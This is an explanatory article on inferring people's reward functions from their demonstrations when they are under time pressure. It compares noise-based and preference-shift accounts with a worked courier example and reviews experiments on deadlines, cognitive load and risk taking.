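# Learning rewards from hurried people: time pressure, choice noise and the limits of inference

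## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what a hurried one leaves unclear

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. A program observes a person driving, delivering parcels or operating a machine, then looks for a reward function (a numerical statement of how good each state, action or outcome is for that person) that would explain the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". But people make mistakes, probably more of them when they are short of time. A person in a hurry may also have a good reason to accept a risk that they would otherwise avoid. A learner that cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate risk will get that person's priorities wrong.

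Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A programmer supplies the reward, and the program finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in econometrics, gives chess as an example where the programmer can write the reward in a line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). A reward for driving is harder to write, and demonstrating the task is much easier. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a motorist balances, including following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed and lane changes. They could drive competently, but admitted that they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

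### Decisions, rewards and features

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has states (where the courier is), actions (which street to take next), probabilities of reaching each new state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The decisions are sequential because an action matters for where it leads as well as for what it yields at once. The value of an action a in a state s, usually written Q, adds the two together:

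Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state, if the person acts optimally from there)

A city has too many states for a learner to estimate a separate reward for each, so Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of known features: w₁ × (first feature) + w₂ × (second feature), and so on. The learner then only has to estimate the weights.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward from GPS data on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and they described each path by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The fitted weights express each turn or mile of local road as an equivalent amount of travel time. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely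 route matched an average of 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest roads. That is modest evidence that drivers weigh more than time, though none of the 22 features measures danger directly. The model also used one set of weights for all drivers and all hours of the day, so it treated hurried trips the same as leisurely ones.

In a much smaller example of the difficulty, a courier can take one of two routes to a customer. The safe route takes 10 minutes and has a hazard of 1, and the fast route takes 6 minutes and has a hazard of 4. When calm, the courier assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and 2 to each unit of hazard.

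| Route | Minutes | Hazard | Reward when calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 1 | −10 − 2 = −12 |
| Fast | 6 | 4 | −6 − 8 = −14 |

The safe route is better by 2. The courier's trade-off ratio, the safety weight divided by the time weight, is also 2, so the courier would give up two minutes to avoid one unit of hazard.

### Running a model of behaviour backwards

The learner needs a model of people who choose imperfectly. If it assumed that every choice was optimal, each one would imply that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative. If a courier took the safe route on Monday and the fast one on Tuesday, the two routes would then have to have equal reward. A reward of zero for everything would also fit these choices, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that it fits any demonstration.

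The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this formula applies widely. A demonstration is an implicit choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. When a learner models a task one action at a time, Q replaces the trajectory's reward in the formula.

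The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably a person chooses the better option, which psychologists call choice consistency. At β = 0 the values have no effect, and the courier is equally likely to take either route. At β = 1 each extra unit of value multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an advantage of 2 gives odds of roughly 7 to 1, and the calm courier takes the safe route 88% of the time. At β = 3 the same courier would take the fast route about once in 400 trips. As β grows without limit, the model reduces to the literal constraints above.

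There is less agreement about what the randomness represents than about the formula. Econometricians, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually assume that the person makes no mistakes. Each option's reward includes a component that the person can see and the analyst cannot, such as a closed road. If these hidden components follow a Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random to the analyst, with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. A wider spread of hidden components means a lower β. Jeon and colleagues instead derive the formula from a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, and a wider margin also means a lower β. So even without time pressure, a low fitted β may reflect a careless courier or only an analyst who can't see everything the courier sees.

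Given a model that predicts behaviour from reward, the learner can use Bayes' rule to infer reward from behaviour. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the courier's hazard weight is either 2 or 0.5, and the learner sees a single trip on the fast route. With β = 1, a courier with weight 2 takes that route 12% of the time and a courier with weight 0.5 takes it 92% of the time, so the trip favours the lower weight by almost 8 to 1. The ratio rises to about 400 to 1 with β = 3, while with β = 0 the trip carries no information about the weight.

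The inference therefore depends heavily on β, which the designer usually sets. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every type of feedback, often chosen by rule of thumb. They found that overestimating β is especially harmful because the learner treats mistakes as firm evidence. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write that most current Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to specify β. In their main experiments, they gave the learner the same β that had generated the simulated demonstrations, which isn't possible with a real courier.

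Even a well-chosen β is normally one number for the whole dataset. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several earlier methods that model human uncertainty or learn a person's particular failings, and notes that they all assume the person's policy (the rule by which they choose actions) is fixed over time. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe studying how β varies with factors such as fatigue as a vital area for future research. Hurry is an obvious candidate for another such factor.

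### Three things that "time pressure" can mean

A decision deadline limits the time to think before choosing. The courier reaches a fork with traffic behind and has three seconds to pick a road, but the parcel can arrive at any time. A task deadline limits the time to finish the job. The parcel is due at noon, but the courier may have had all morning to study the map. Cognitive load is a second mental task, such as remembering a string of digits, that leaves less mental capacity for the choice without limiting the time.

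Decision deadlines and task deadlines can affect behavior quite differently. A decision deadline cuts deliberation short but doesn't change the penalty for taking a slow route. A task deadline, at least in its pure form, penalizes slow actions but leaves time to think. If a learner's data has a field marked "hurried", the data must also specify which kind of deadline the field records.

In real work they tend to occur together. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, studied a mixed case in which delay itself loses opportunities or reduces the payoff, so a person can go wrong by deciding too soon or too late. In their computer simulations, a crude rule did very well under this kind of pressure. The rule was to choose the option that is best on the most important attribute and ignore the other attributes. A courier who followed it would be ignoring information deliberately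 and with good reason.

Having a time limit is also different from feeling rushed. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello treat time constraints as deadlines that may be external or self-imposed, and they compare three models of how people perceive the resulting pressure. How researchers manipulate the pressure matters too. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a summary of a meta-analysis of 213 effect sizes from 83 papers, reports more risk taking when studies compare pressure with no pressure than when they compare high pressure with low. If results vary with the comparison within one research tradition, grouping deadlines, lateness penalties and memory tasks under a single label is likely to mislead.

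### Four explanations for one number

When the courier is in a hurry, the safe route's share of trips falls from 88% to 73%, and the fast route takes up the rest. At least four explanations fit this change.

The courier may be choosing more noisily. In that case, the weights on minutes and hazard are unchanged, the safe route is still better by 2, and only β has fallen. This noise moves the probability of choosing each route towards one half, so it would produce extra safe trips just as readily if the fast route were better.

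The courier may instead be making a systematic error. A rushed person might look only a few steps ahead and miss a dangerous junction near the end of the fast route, fall back on a habit of taking the main road, or underestimate the hazard. The reward weights are again unchanged, but the mistakes favour speed, and a lower β alone does not capture a bias in one direction.

A third possibility is that the courier's preference itself changes under pressure, so that danger matters less or time matters more, with no outside circumstance to explain the change. Most IRL methods rule this out by assuming a static reward, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025). Without that assumption, the reward can be ambiguous at every time step. The paper addresses this by adding structure, for instance by looking for the reward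 sequence that switches the fewest times.

Finally, the courier's preferences may be unchanged while being late has worse consequences. If the customer refuses parcels after noon, saving four minutes may be worth much more than it is on an ordinary day, and a courier with the same values on both days would rightly take the fast route more often. The error is in the learner's list of features, which includes minutes and hazard but not late arrival, so the learner attributes the effect of changed circumstances to a change in the courier.

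Nothing stops several of these from operating at once, and the 73% by itself does not favour any of them.

### Why a robot needs the right one

The 73% figure is enough to predict the courier's next hurried trip, but people learn rewards in order to use them in other situations. Abbeel and Ng cite the founding idea of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is the most "transferable definition of the task". The largest published application depends on this transferability. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned travellers' route preferences from past trips and report a 16–24% improvement in route quality at a global scale. Rawat and Rust put the number of trips at 110 million.

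Suppose a delivery robot learns from the hurried courier but works at night, when nobody is waiting. If it matched the courier's average time and hazard, it would incur a hazard of about 1.8 per trip, compared with about 1.4 for the calm courier, to save minutes that no one needs. If it instead maximises a reward learned with a Boltzmann model, it behaves perfectly on these two roads, because the hurried courier still takes the safe route on most trips and the learner therefore ranks that route first. The error appears on a different map, where a detour takes 9 extra minutes and removes 5 units of hazard. With the calm trade-off ratio of 2, avoiding that hazard is worth 10 minutes, so the robot takes the detour. If the learner has inferred a ratio of 1.5 from the hurried trips, avoiding the hazard is worth only 7.5 minutes, so the robot takes the more dangerous route.

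Noise, a one-sided error and a higher penalty for lateness are all explanations that support using the calm ratio for the night shift. If the courier's preferences changed instead, someone must decide whether the robot should serve the calm priorities or the hurried ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, which is a problem even for calm demonstrations.

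The explanations again imply different behavior when the same robot has a parcel due at noon. If the courier made additional fast trips to avoid being late, the robot should also accept more hazard to arrive on time. If those trips were mistakes, copying them would add danger that the courier never wanted.

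## Modelling hurry as extra noise in choice

The simplest account of the courier's extra fast trips is that they are random mistakes. The reward stays as it was on a calm day, and pressure lowers β. One convenient formula is

β(c) = exp(b − ηc)

where c measures pressure (it could be 0 for a calm trip and 1 for a hurried one), b sets the calm level of β, and η sets how quickly choices become noisier. The exponential keeps β above zero, so no amount of pressure makes the worse of two routes the more likely one.

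With b = 0 and η = 0.69, each unit of pressure halves β. The courier then takes the safe route 88% of the time at c = 0 and 73% at c = 1, as in the earlier example, and 62% at c = 2. The trade-off ratio stays at 2, but hurried trips carry less evidence about it. A single fast trip favours the lower hazard weight by almost 8 to 1 at β = 1, but by less than 3 to 1 at β = 0.5.

Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.5 is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale, but the ratio of hurried β to calm β is meaningful at any scale, provided the reward is the same in both conditions.

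Other researchers have varied β for different reasons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard baseline in which all demonstrators share one reward but each has a separate β. Replacing demonstrators with levels of pressure gives the hurry model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for individual comparisons between a language model's answers when a second model judges that a cognitive bias probably shaped the person's choice. The adjustment depends on which answer the person chose, because a β set for the whole situation would also discount people who avoided the bias. β(c) is set for the whole situation, so it discounts a hurried safe trip as much as a hurried fast one. That is correct if hurry only adds noise, since a safe trip can then be an accident too, but it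 wastes information if hurried mistakes are mostly in one direction.

Bajgar and colleagues offer some guidance on how far to lower β. In simulated gridworlds (small maps made of squares) with few demonstrations, their method did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one.

### Settling for less

One reason to expect a lower β is the derivation by Jeon and colleagues, in which a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some margin. They take the idea from Herbert Simon, who proposed that people satisfice instead of maximising.

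Many patterns of choice have the same average value. Suppose the courier has a third route worth −16, alongside the safe route at −12 and the fast one at −14, and falls short of the best route by 0.54 on average. The courier could be taking the fast route on 27% of trips or the third route on 13.5%, and the safe route on the rest. To choose among such patterns, Jeon and colleagues apply the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probabilities that have the required average. They aim to assume nothing about the person beyond the size of the shortfall.

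The solution to this problem is always a Boltzmann distribution. For the three routes it gives shares of about 77%, 18% and 4%, with β = 0.72. Because average reward rises with β, each margin corresponds to exactly one β. Zero shortfall corresponds to an infinite β, and a shortfall equal to that of random choice corresponds to β = 0. A larger shortfall requires a negative β, which the exponential formula for β(c) rules out.

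This derivation does not include time. The idea that a hurried person accepts a larger margin is plausible, but it is an extra assumption. A fixed margin also does not imply a fixed β. With only the first two routes, the same shortfall of 0.54 gives β = 0.5, not 0.72. If time pressure determined how much reward a person would forgo, β would change with the options on offer, and it would be wrong to use a single curve β(c) for every decision.

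### A default that takes over when time is short

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, bring time in directly. In their model, a person starts with a default policy (what they would do with no time to deliberate) and moves away from it at a cost. The person's choice probabilities maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × (divergence from the default policy)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in units of information how far one set of probabilities is from another. A low β makes moving away expensive. The solution is

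P(option) ∝ default probability of option × exp(β × utility of option)

A model with a default is the same as the ordinary Boltzmann model if the default gives every option the same probability. Otherwise the two differ most when β is low. Liu and Gershman (2025) note in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* that as β approaches 0, the ordinary model approaches uniform choice, while a model with a default approaches the default.

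*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a mechanism that would make β grow with time. The person draws candidate actions from the default distribution and accepts or rejects each one, with better candidates more likely to pass. A higher β means a stricter test and more draws. If one of eight equally likely candidates is right, a perfectly strict person needs eight draws on average, while a person with β = 0 accepts the first draw.

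Ortega and Stocker tested the model on 30 people, using puzzles with eight possible answers and one solution. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles in a ring, and the participant had to set three central colours so that every patch matched in at least one position. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds each, participants did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They were not told how long a trial would last and got only a cue one second before it ended, so they could not plan a strategy around the deadline.

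Ortega and Stocker fitted one β for each duration and, for each puzzle, one set of utilities shared across durations. β rose by roughly the same amount each time the duration doubled. The average mismatch between predicted and observed choice probabilities was 0.0347 bits with a default policy and 0.0498 bits with the ordinary Boltzmann formula. Some of the better fit with a default policy may come from added flexibility, since they estimated that policy from the same choices they were fitting.

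This is good evidence that people with less time solve puzzles less reliably and fall back on familiar answers, but it is weaker evidence about a courier. The fitted "utility" of an answer mostly reflects whether the participant had learned that it was correct. On an unpractised puzzle, the utilities were fairly flat and varied from person to person. Participants also didn't have to trade one good thing for another, as the courier trades minutes for safety.

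The experiment also does not establish that the exponential formula is correct. If c is the number of times the available time has been halved, exp(b − ηc) multiplies β by the same factor at each halving, but in the puzzle data β falls by a roughly constant amount. That pattern cannot hold for very short deadlines, because repeated subtraction would eventually make β negative.

### Errors that ignore the stakes

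The chance of a mistake need not depend on the options' values. Game theorists have long modelled mistakes as a "trembling hand", an occasional slip that can land on any option. In Reinhard Selten's 1975 version, the slips are vanishingly rare. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises this because large deviations are common in experiments. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) traces a version with a substantial error rate to Harless and Camerer (1994). In that version, the person picks at random on a fixed share τ of occasions and otherwise chooses the best option. With two options, they choose the better one with probability 1 − τ/2.

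Both models can match the hurried courier's 73%, one with β = 0.5 and the other with τ = 0.54, but their predictions then differ for every other decision.

| Advantage of the better route | Wrong choices, calm (β = 1) | Wrong choices, hurried (β = 0.5) | Wrong choices, hurried (trembling hand, τ = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 48% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 27% |

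Under the Boltzmann model, most errors are small. Halving β makes the grave error in the last row about 150 times as frequent, but it still happens on fewer than 1 trip in 100. The trembling-hand model gives a grave error the same probability as a trivial one. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) notes that, of the two, only the Boltzmann rule (which economists call logit) makes worse mistakes less likely.

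A fixed error rate can imply that a courier drives the wrong way down a motorway on a quarter of hurried trips, which is not believable. But an error rate that shrinks towards zero as the stakes grow may also be wrong, because people press the wrong button or misread a sign whatever the consequences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined the two models for this reason in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their reward learner used a Boltzmann formula for people's comparisons of short video clips, plus a 10% chance that the person answered at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tried fitting that rate to data, noting that Christiano and colleagues had not explained how they chose 10%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, also has both a β and a separate probability of a wrong answer.

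The extra term greatly changes what a learner infers from a rare event. Suppose the courier once takes a route that is worse by 10 under the reward the learner currently considers most likely, and better by 10 under a rival reward. With β = 1 and no trembling, that trip favours the rival by about 22,000 to 1. With a 10% chance of a random choice, the ratio falls to 19 to 1. A learner that models hurry only through β can therefore drastically change its estimate of a person's priorities because of one slip, unless it sets β very low for every hurried decision, including the easy ones.

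### The mark of pure noise

If one option is better than the other by Δ, the Boltzmann model gives log-odds of β × Δ in favour of the better option. Time pressure lowers β but does not change Δ. With two options and no default policy, each option's share of choices therefore moves towards 50% as pressure rises, but never crosses it. A trembling-hand model also never moves a share past 50%.

The Boltzmann version also predicts, more exactly, that the log-odds of every pair shrink by the same factor. If hurry lowers the courier's chance of taking the safe route from 88% to 73%, it should lower a 95% choice to about 81% and raise a 20% choice to 33%.

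A share that crosses 50% is thus evidence against pure noise only under the stated conditions. A default policy can also produce a crossing, even if the reward stays the same. If the courier's default is to take the fast road 80% of the time, the safe route's share is 65% at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.5. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) report a broadly similar shift towards frequently used responses when people have less time.

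Pooling people's choices can also create a crossing of one half that no individual shows. Suppose 60% of couriers slightly prefer the safe route, by 1, and the other 40% strongly prefer the fast one, by 10. At β = 5, the safe route gets about 60% of all trips. At β = 0.5, its share falls to 38%, because the first group chooses almost as if indifferent while the second group's choices hardly change. Yet each courier's own share has only moved towards one half, without crossing it. The test therefore needs repeated choices from the same person, or at least a model of how people differ.

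The number of options also affects the choice probabilities. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann model puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases, because it counts each as a separate alternative. If a map lists four nearly identical versions of the fast road and one safe road, a courier with a very low β takes some version of the fast road 80% of the time. An analyst who recorded only "safe" or "fast" would see what looked like a growing preference for speed.

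### Noise that reverses a sequential choice

In sequential tasks, the same counting effect can be hidden inside the value of a state. Maximum-entropy IRL, in its usual modern form, does not value a state by its best action. It replaces the maximum with a soft version, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. With β written in, the soft value is

V(s) = (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions a

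β now enters twice, once in how reliably the person chooses and once in what the states are worth.

Suppose option X gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Option Y gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. There is no discounting. X is better, since choosing Y can never yield more than 0.5. Yet the soft value of Y is 0.5 + (ln 4)/β, which is 0.78 at β = 5 and 1.19 at β = 2. Y's soft value exceeds X's when β is below about 2.8.

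| β | Soft value of Y | Share choosing X, maximum-entropy IRL | Share choosing X, softmax over optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 40% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 29% | 62% |

The last column applies the Boltzmann formula, also called softmax, to the optimal Q defined at the start. Y is therefore worth 0.5 at every β, and X's share falls towards 50% without crossing it. The probabilities in the maximum-entropy column are exactly those of a one-step choice between X, worth 1, and Y, worth 0.5, by a person whose default policy is to choose Y 80% of the time.

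Pitis interprets the extra value of Y as an option premium, the value of being able to choose for oneself. That makes sense under the econometricians' reading of β, in which each action has a hidden component that the person will see before choosing. Someone who can wait to find out which of four streets is clear is better off than someone with only one street, and the advantage grows as conditions vary more. The interpretation makes little sense if a low β represents hurried mistakes, because a careless person gains nothing from having four ways to get 0.5 instead of one.

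Using the wrong version distorts the learned reward. Suppose a hurried courier follows a softmax over optimal values and chooses X 73% of the time at β = 2. A learner that is given β and the payoff of X, but uses soft values, will infer that the four actions behind Y each have a payoff of about −0.19, when the true payoff is 0.5.

Another possibility is that people anticipate their own mistakes and value a state by the average reward they expect to get there. Pitis notes that adding an option can then lower a state's value. Suppose Z offers two actions, with rewards of 1.1 and 0.5. At β = 5 the person nearly always picks the better one, so Z is worth 1.07 and beats X. At β = 2 mistakes are more frequent, so Z's value falls to 0.96 and X becomes the better choice. For the same reason, a courier who knows that hurry causes wrong turns might be right to avoid a complicated junction, even though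 the reward for each outcome has not changed.

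## Experiments on whether deadlines and mental load change noise or preferences

Suppose people choose the riskier of two gambles with similar average payoffs in 40% of choices when they have plenty of time, and in 45% under a tight deadline. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) point out that such a change could mean people dislike risk less or just make more mistakes, since unsystematic mistakes also move the share towards 50%. In the Boltzmann model, halving β raises the share from 40% to 45% without any change in preferences.

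A different pair of gambles can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the risky gamble is clearly more attractive, and calm people choose it 80% of the time. Halving β lowers that share to 67%, whereas a greater liking for risk raises it (to 83%, if the log-odds move by the same amount as in the first pair). An experiment therefore needs some pairs where people usually choose the risky gamble and some where they usually don't, and preferably many choices from each person.

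### The same people with 2 seconds and with 30

In Olschewski and Rieskamp's first experiment, 43 participants at the University of Basel each made 240 choices between gambles drawn as pie charts. The same 120 pairs appeared in two blocks, one with a 30-second limit per choice and the other with a 2-second limit. In a pretest, people took a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two guaranteed amounts was larger, so 2 seconds left very little time for weighing probabilities. The experimenters paid out one choice at random, and paid no bonus if the participant had missed the deadline for that choice.

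For the second experiment, they recruited 60 students and set each student's time limit at the 25th percentile of that student's response times in 75 practice choices. The limits averaged 4.1 seconds.

The model calculates a gamble's value as its average payoff plus a risk weight times the standard deviation of its payoffs. A negative risk weight means the person dislikes variation in payoffs. The probability of choosing one gamble over another depends on the difference in their values divided by a noise parameter, which plays the role of 1/β. The curve is a probit, which has nearly the same shape as the Boltzmann formula for two options. The model is hierarchical and Bayesian, so it estimates each person's risk weight and noise together with the distribution of both across the group.

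| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the riskier gamble, calm → hurried | 36% → 40% | 34% → 38% |
| Average risk weight | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Change in risk weight when hurried (95% interval) | −0.02 (−0.18 to 0.12) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
| Noise, calm → hurried | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.36 |
| Probability of using a simple rule, calm → hurried | 4% → 23% | 21% → 38% |

Olschewski and Rieskamp report half the difference in risk weight between conditions, and the table gives the full difference. Time pressure reduced choice consistency, measured as β, by about half in the first experiment and by more than a quarter in the second, but the risk weight hardly changed. Replacing the probit with a Boltzmann curve or a trembling-hand model gave the same result. However, the intervals are not especially narrow. In the first experiment, they are consistent with a fall in risk aversion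 of 0.12, almost a third of the average risk weight, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in preference.

Some evidence from the second experiment depends less on the model. In 30 pairs, one gamble dominated the other, meaning it was the better choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the dominated gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3.3% of the time when calm and 9.7% when hurried. When it was the safer one, the rate rose from 16.8% to 22.5%. The rate of mistakes rose by about 6 percentage points in both cases, and a growing taste for risk would not explain the rise when the dominated gamble was the safer one.

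The high rate of dominated safe choices among calm participants raises a question about the value formula. With a risk weight of −0.57, the formula ranks a certain 5 above a gamble that pays 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10% probability, although the gamble can never pay less than 5. A clear mistake then counts as the correct choice under the model. This doesn't undo the finding on consistency, but whether a choice counts as noise or preference always depends on the formula that defines the preference.

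The last row of the table concerns shortcuts, simple rules that compare one outcome of each gamble at a time and stop at the first noticeable difference. The most common rule started with the worst outcomes, which usually favours the safer gamble, so it can't easily explain why risky choices rose. The increase in rule use was statistically credible only in the first experiment. In both experiments, noise still rose with pressure after the model allowed for these rules.

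### A mental load without a deadline

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, had reached a similar conclusion using cognitive load. Their participants did an n-back task, in which they followed a stream of items and said whether the current one matched the item n places earlier. Each participant made choices under different levels of load in one of three experiments, which covered risk, smaller rewards sooner against larger rewards later, and strategic interaction with others. Load mostly made choices less consistent rather than changing preferences, both for individuals and for the group. Noise can therefore rise without time pressure and in choices other than gambles.

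But mental load does not always add noise. In *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) asked 178 students in Athens to remember either an eight-digit or a one-digit number while dividing points between two accounts. A coin flip would later decide which account paid out, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied over 60 rounds. Putting more points in the account with the better exchange rate raised both the average payoff and the risk.

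They then checked whether each person's 60 choices could all come from one stable ranking. Their main index is 1 when the choices contain no contradictions. It averaged 0.78 for simulated people who chose at random, and its median was 0.97 in both groups. Attitudes to risk did not differ detectably either, with 48.6% of points going to the cheaper account under the heavy load and 49.8% under the light one. The heavy load did affect other tasks, cutting the success rate in mental multiplication from 56% to 39%.

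Unlimited time is one likely reason for the difference. The students could take as long as they wanted over each division of points, and Drichoutis and Nayga suggest that those with eight digits to remember may have compensated by deciding more slowly. This group recalled the number correctly only 37% of the time after dividing the points, compared with 98% for the one-digit group, so some may also have stopped trying to remember it. An n-back task is harder to ignore because new items keep arriving.

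The index also differs slightly from β, because it measures whether any ranking fits the choices, even if it isn't the person's usual one. Someone who gave up thinking and split the points equally every time would get a perfect score. If many students had done this under load, their measured risk aversion should have risen, and it didn't. So the result is reasonable evidence that people can cope with a distraction when nobody is rushing them. A courier distracted by a radio but with no deadline might just take longer at each fork.

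### A preference shift that noise did not remove

The main evidence against the pure-noise account comes from *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), which reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Every question in the comparison below offered a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip. In the US, for instance, participants could accept a sure loss of between $1 and $2.50 or take a 50% chance of losing $5.

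The experimenters randomly assigned people either to answer within 7 seconds or to wait before they could answer. The wait was 7 seconds in Sweden and the US and 20 seconds in Austria. Each person answered only four or five questions about gains and the same number about losses.

| Sample | Chose the gamble over a sure gain, forced wait → 7-second limit | Chose the gamble over a sure loss, forced wait → 7-second limit |
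|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 73.0% → 64.6% | 34.7% → 43.3% |
| United States | 78.8% → 69.0% | 54.0% → 62.8% |
| Austria, first experiment | 52.2% → 45.3% | 44.5% → 52.5% |
| Austria, second experiment | 59.4% → 59.5% | 39.5% → 45.3% |

Extra noise could explain both Swedish results, because both shares move towards 50%, and it could also explain the American result on gains. It explains the American result on losses much less well, because that share starts above 50% and moves further away. In the first Austrian experiment, the shares cross 50% in both columns, but the shares under time pressure are close enough to 50% that chance could explain the crossing.

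The averages also don't show how the shares varied from question to question. Kirchler and colleagues plotted how often people gambled against the size of the sure loss, and the deadline shifted the curve towards more gambling in all four experiments. But in Basel, the curves for calm and hurried choices crossed. Hurried people chose the risky gamble more often when it was unattractive and less often when it was attractive, as expected from extra noise.

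Even the American result does not rule out noise, because it pools different people, as in the earlier example with two groups of couriers. Suppose 45% of people strongly prefer to gamble on losses and almost always do, while the other 55% mildly prefer the sure loss and gamble 16% of the time. Overall, people then gamble in 54% of choices. Extra noise might raise the second group's figure to 33% and barely change the first group's, raising the overall share to 63%. This is a serious possibility because Americans did differ widely in how often they gambled on losses (the standard deviation was 39 percentage points with the forced wait), and with four choices per person, the raw shares can't rule it out.

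Kirchler and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the explanations. In their model, a gain of z dollars counts as z^γ and a loss of z dollars counts as −(z^γ). When γ is 1, the person is risk-neutral. When γ is below 1, the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size, so a coin flip between losing $5 and losing nothing looks better than a sure loss of $2.50. A separate parameter measures noise in dollars and again works like 1/β.

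Across all four experiments, noise was higher under the deadline than after the wait, at 0.89 against 0.62 for gains and 1.07 against 0.83 for losses. These figures imply that β under the deadline was 70% to 78% of its value after the wait. The preference parameter γ also changed, and was lower under the deadline, at 0.89 against 0.92 for gains and 0.77 against 0.85 for losses. Both differences in γ were statistically significant, but only the one for losses was significant in every experiment.

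In the US sample, γ for losses fell from 0.59 after a wait to 0.44 under the deadline. After a wait, the average participant in the model would accept a sure loss of up to $1.54 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $5, compared with $1.02 under the deadline. The fitted noise for American losses was almost identical in the two conditions, so in the model, practically the whole change comes from preference.

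However, that attribution depends on the model's assumption that everyone within a given treatment and sample has the same γ and the same noise. The model cannot represent the mixture of strong gamblers and mild avoiders described above, so its estimates of those two numbers absorb the differences between people. A shift in γ might therefore come partly from extra noise acting on a varied group.

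Kirchler and colleagues have some further evidence for a real shift in preferences. In the second Austrian experiment, they gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting but wrong answers. Within each treatment, high scorers were closer to neutral about risky losses, even after the model allowed for their lower noise. If less reflective people are generally keener to gamble on losses, preventing reflection may plausibly have a similar effect. But a correlation between people is only indirect evidence of how a deadline affects an individual.

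### Whether the deadline or the wait caused the shift

Comparing a group under a deadline only with a group forced to wait cannot show whether the deadline made people bolder or the wait made them more careful. The second Austrian experiment also included a third group with no deadline and no compulsory wait. Each group had 202 people.

| | Forced wait | No constraint | 7-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
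| Chose the gamble, losses | 39.5% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| γ, losses | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Noise, losses | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Chose the gamble, gains | 59.4% | 64.1% | 59.5% |
| γ, gains | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Noise, gains | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

For losses, people with a deadline had the same measured preference as people with no time constraint, and only the group that had to wait differed. Noise was lowest with the forced wait, higher with no constraint and highest with the deadline. The difference in noise between the deadline and no constraint was clear for gains (p = 0.013) but less clear for losses (p = 0.08).

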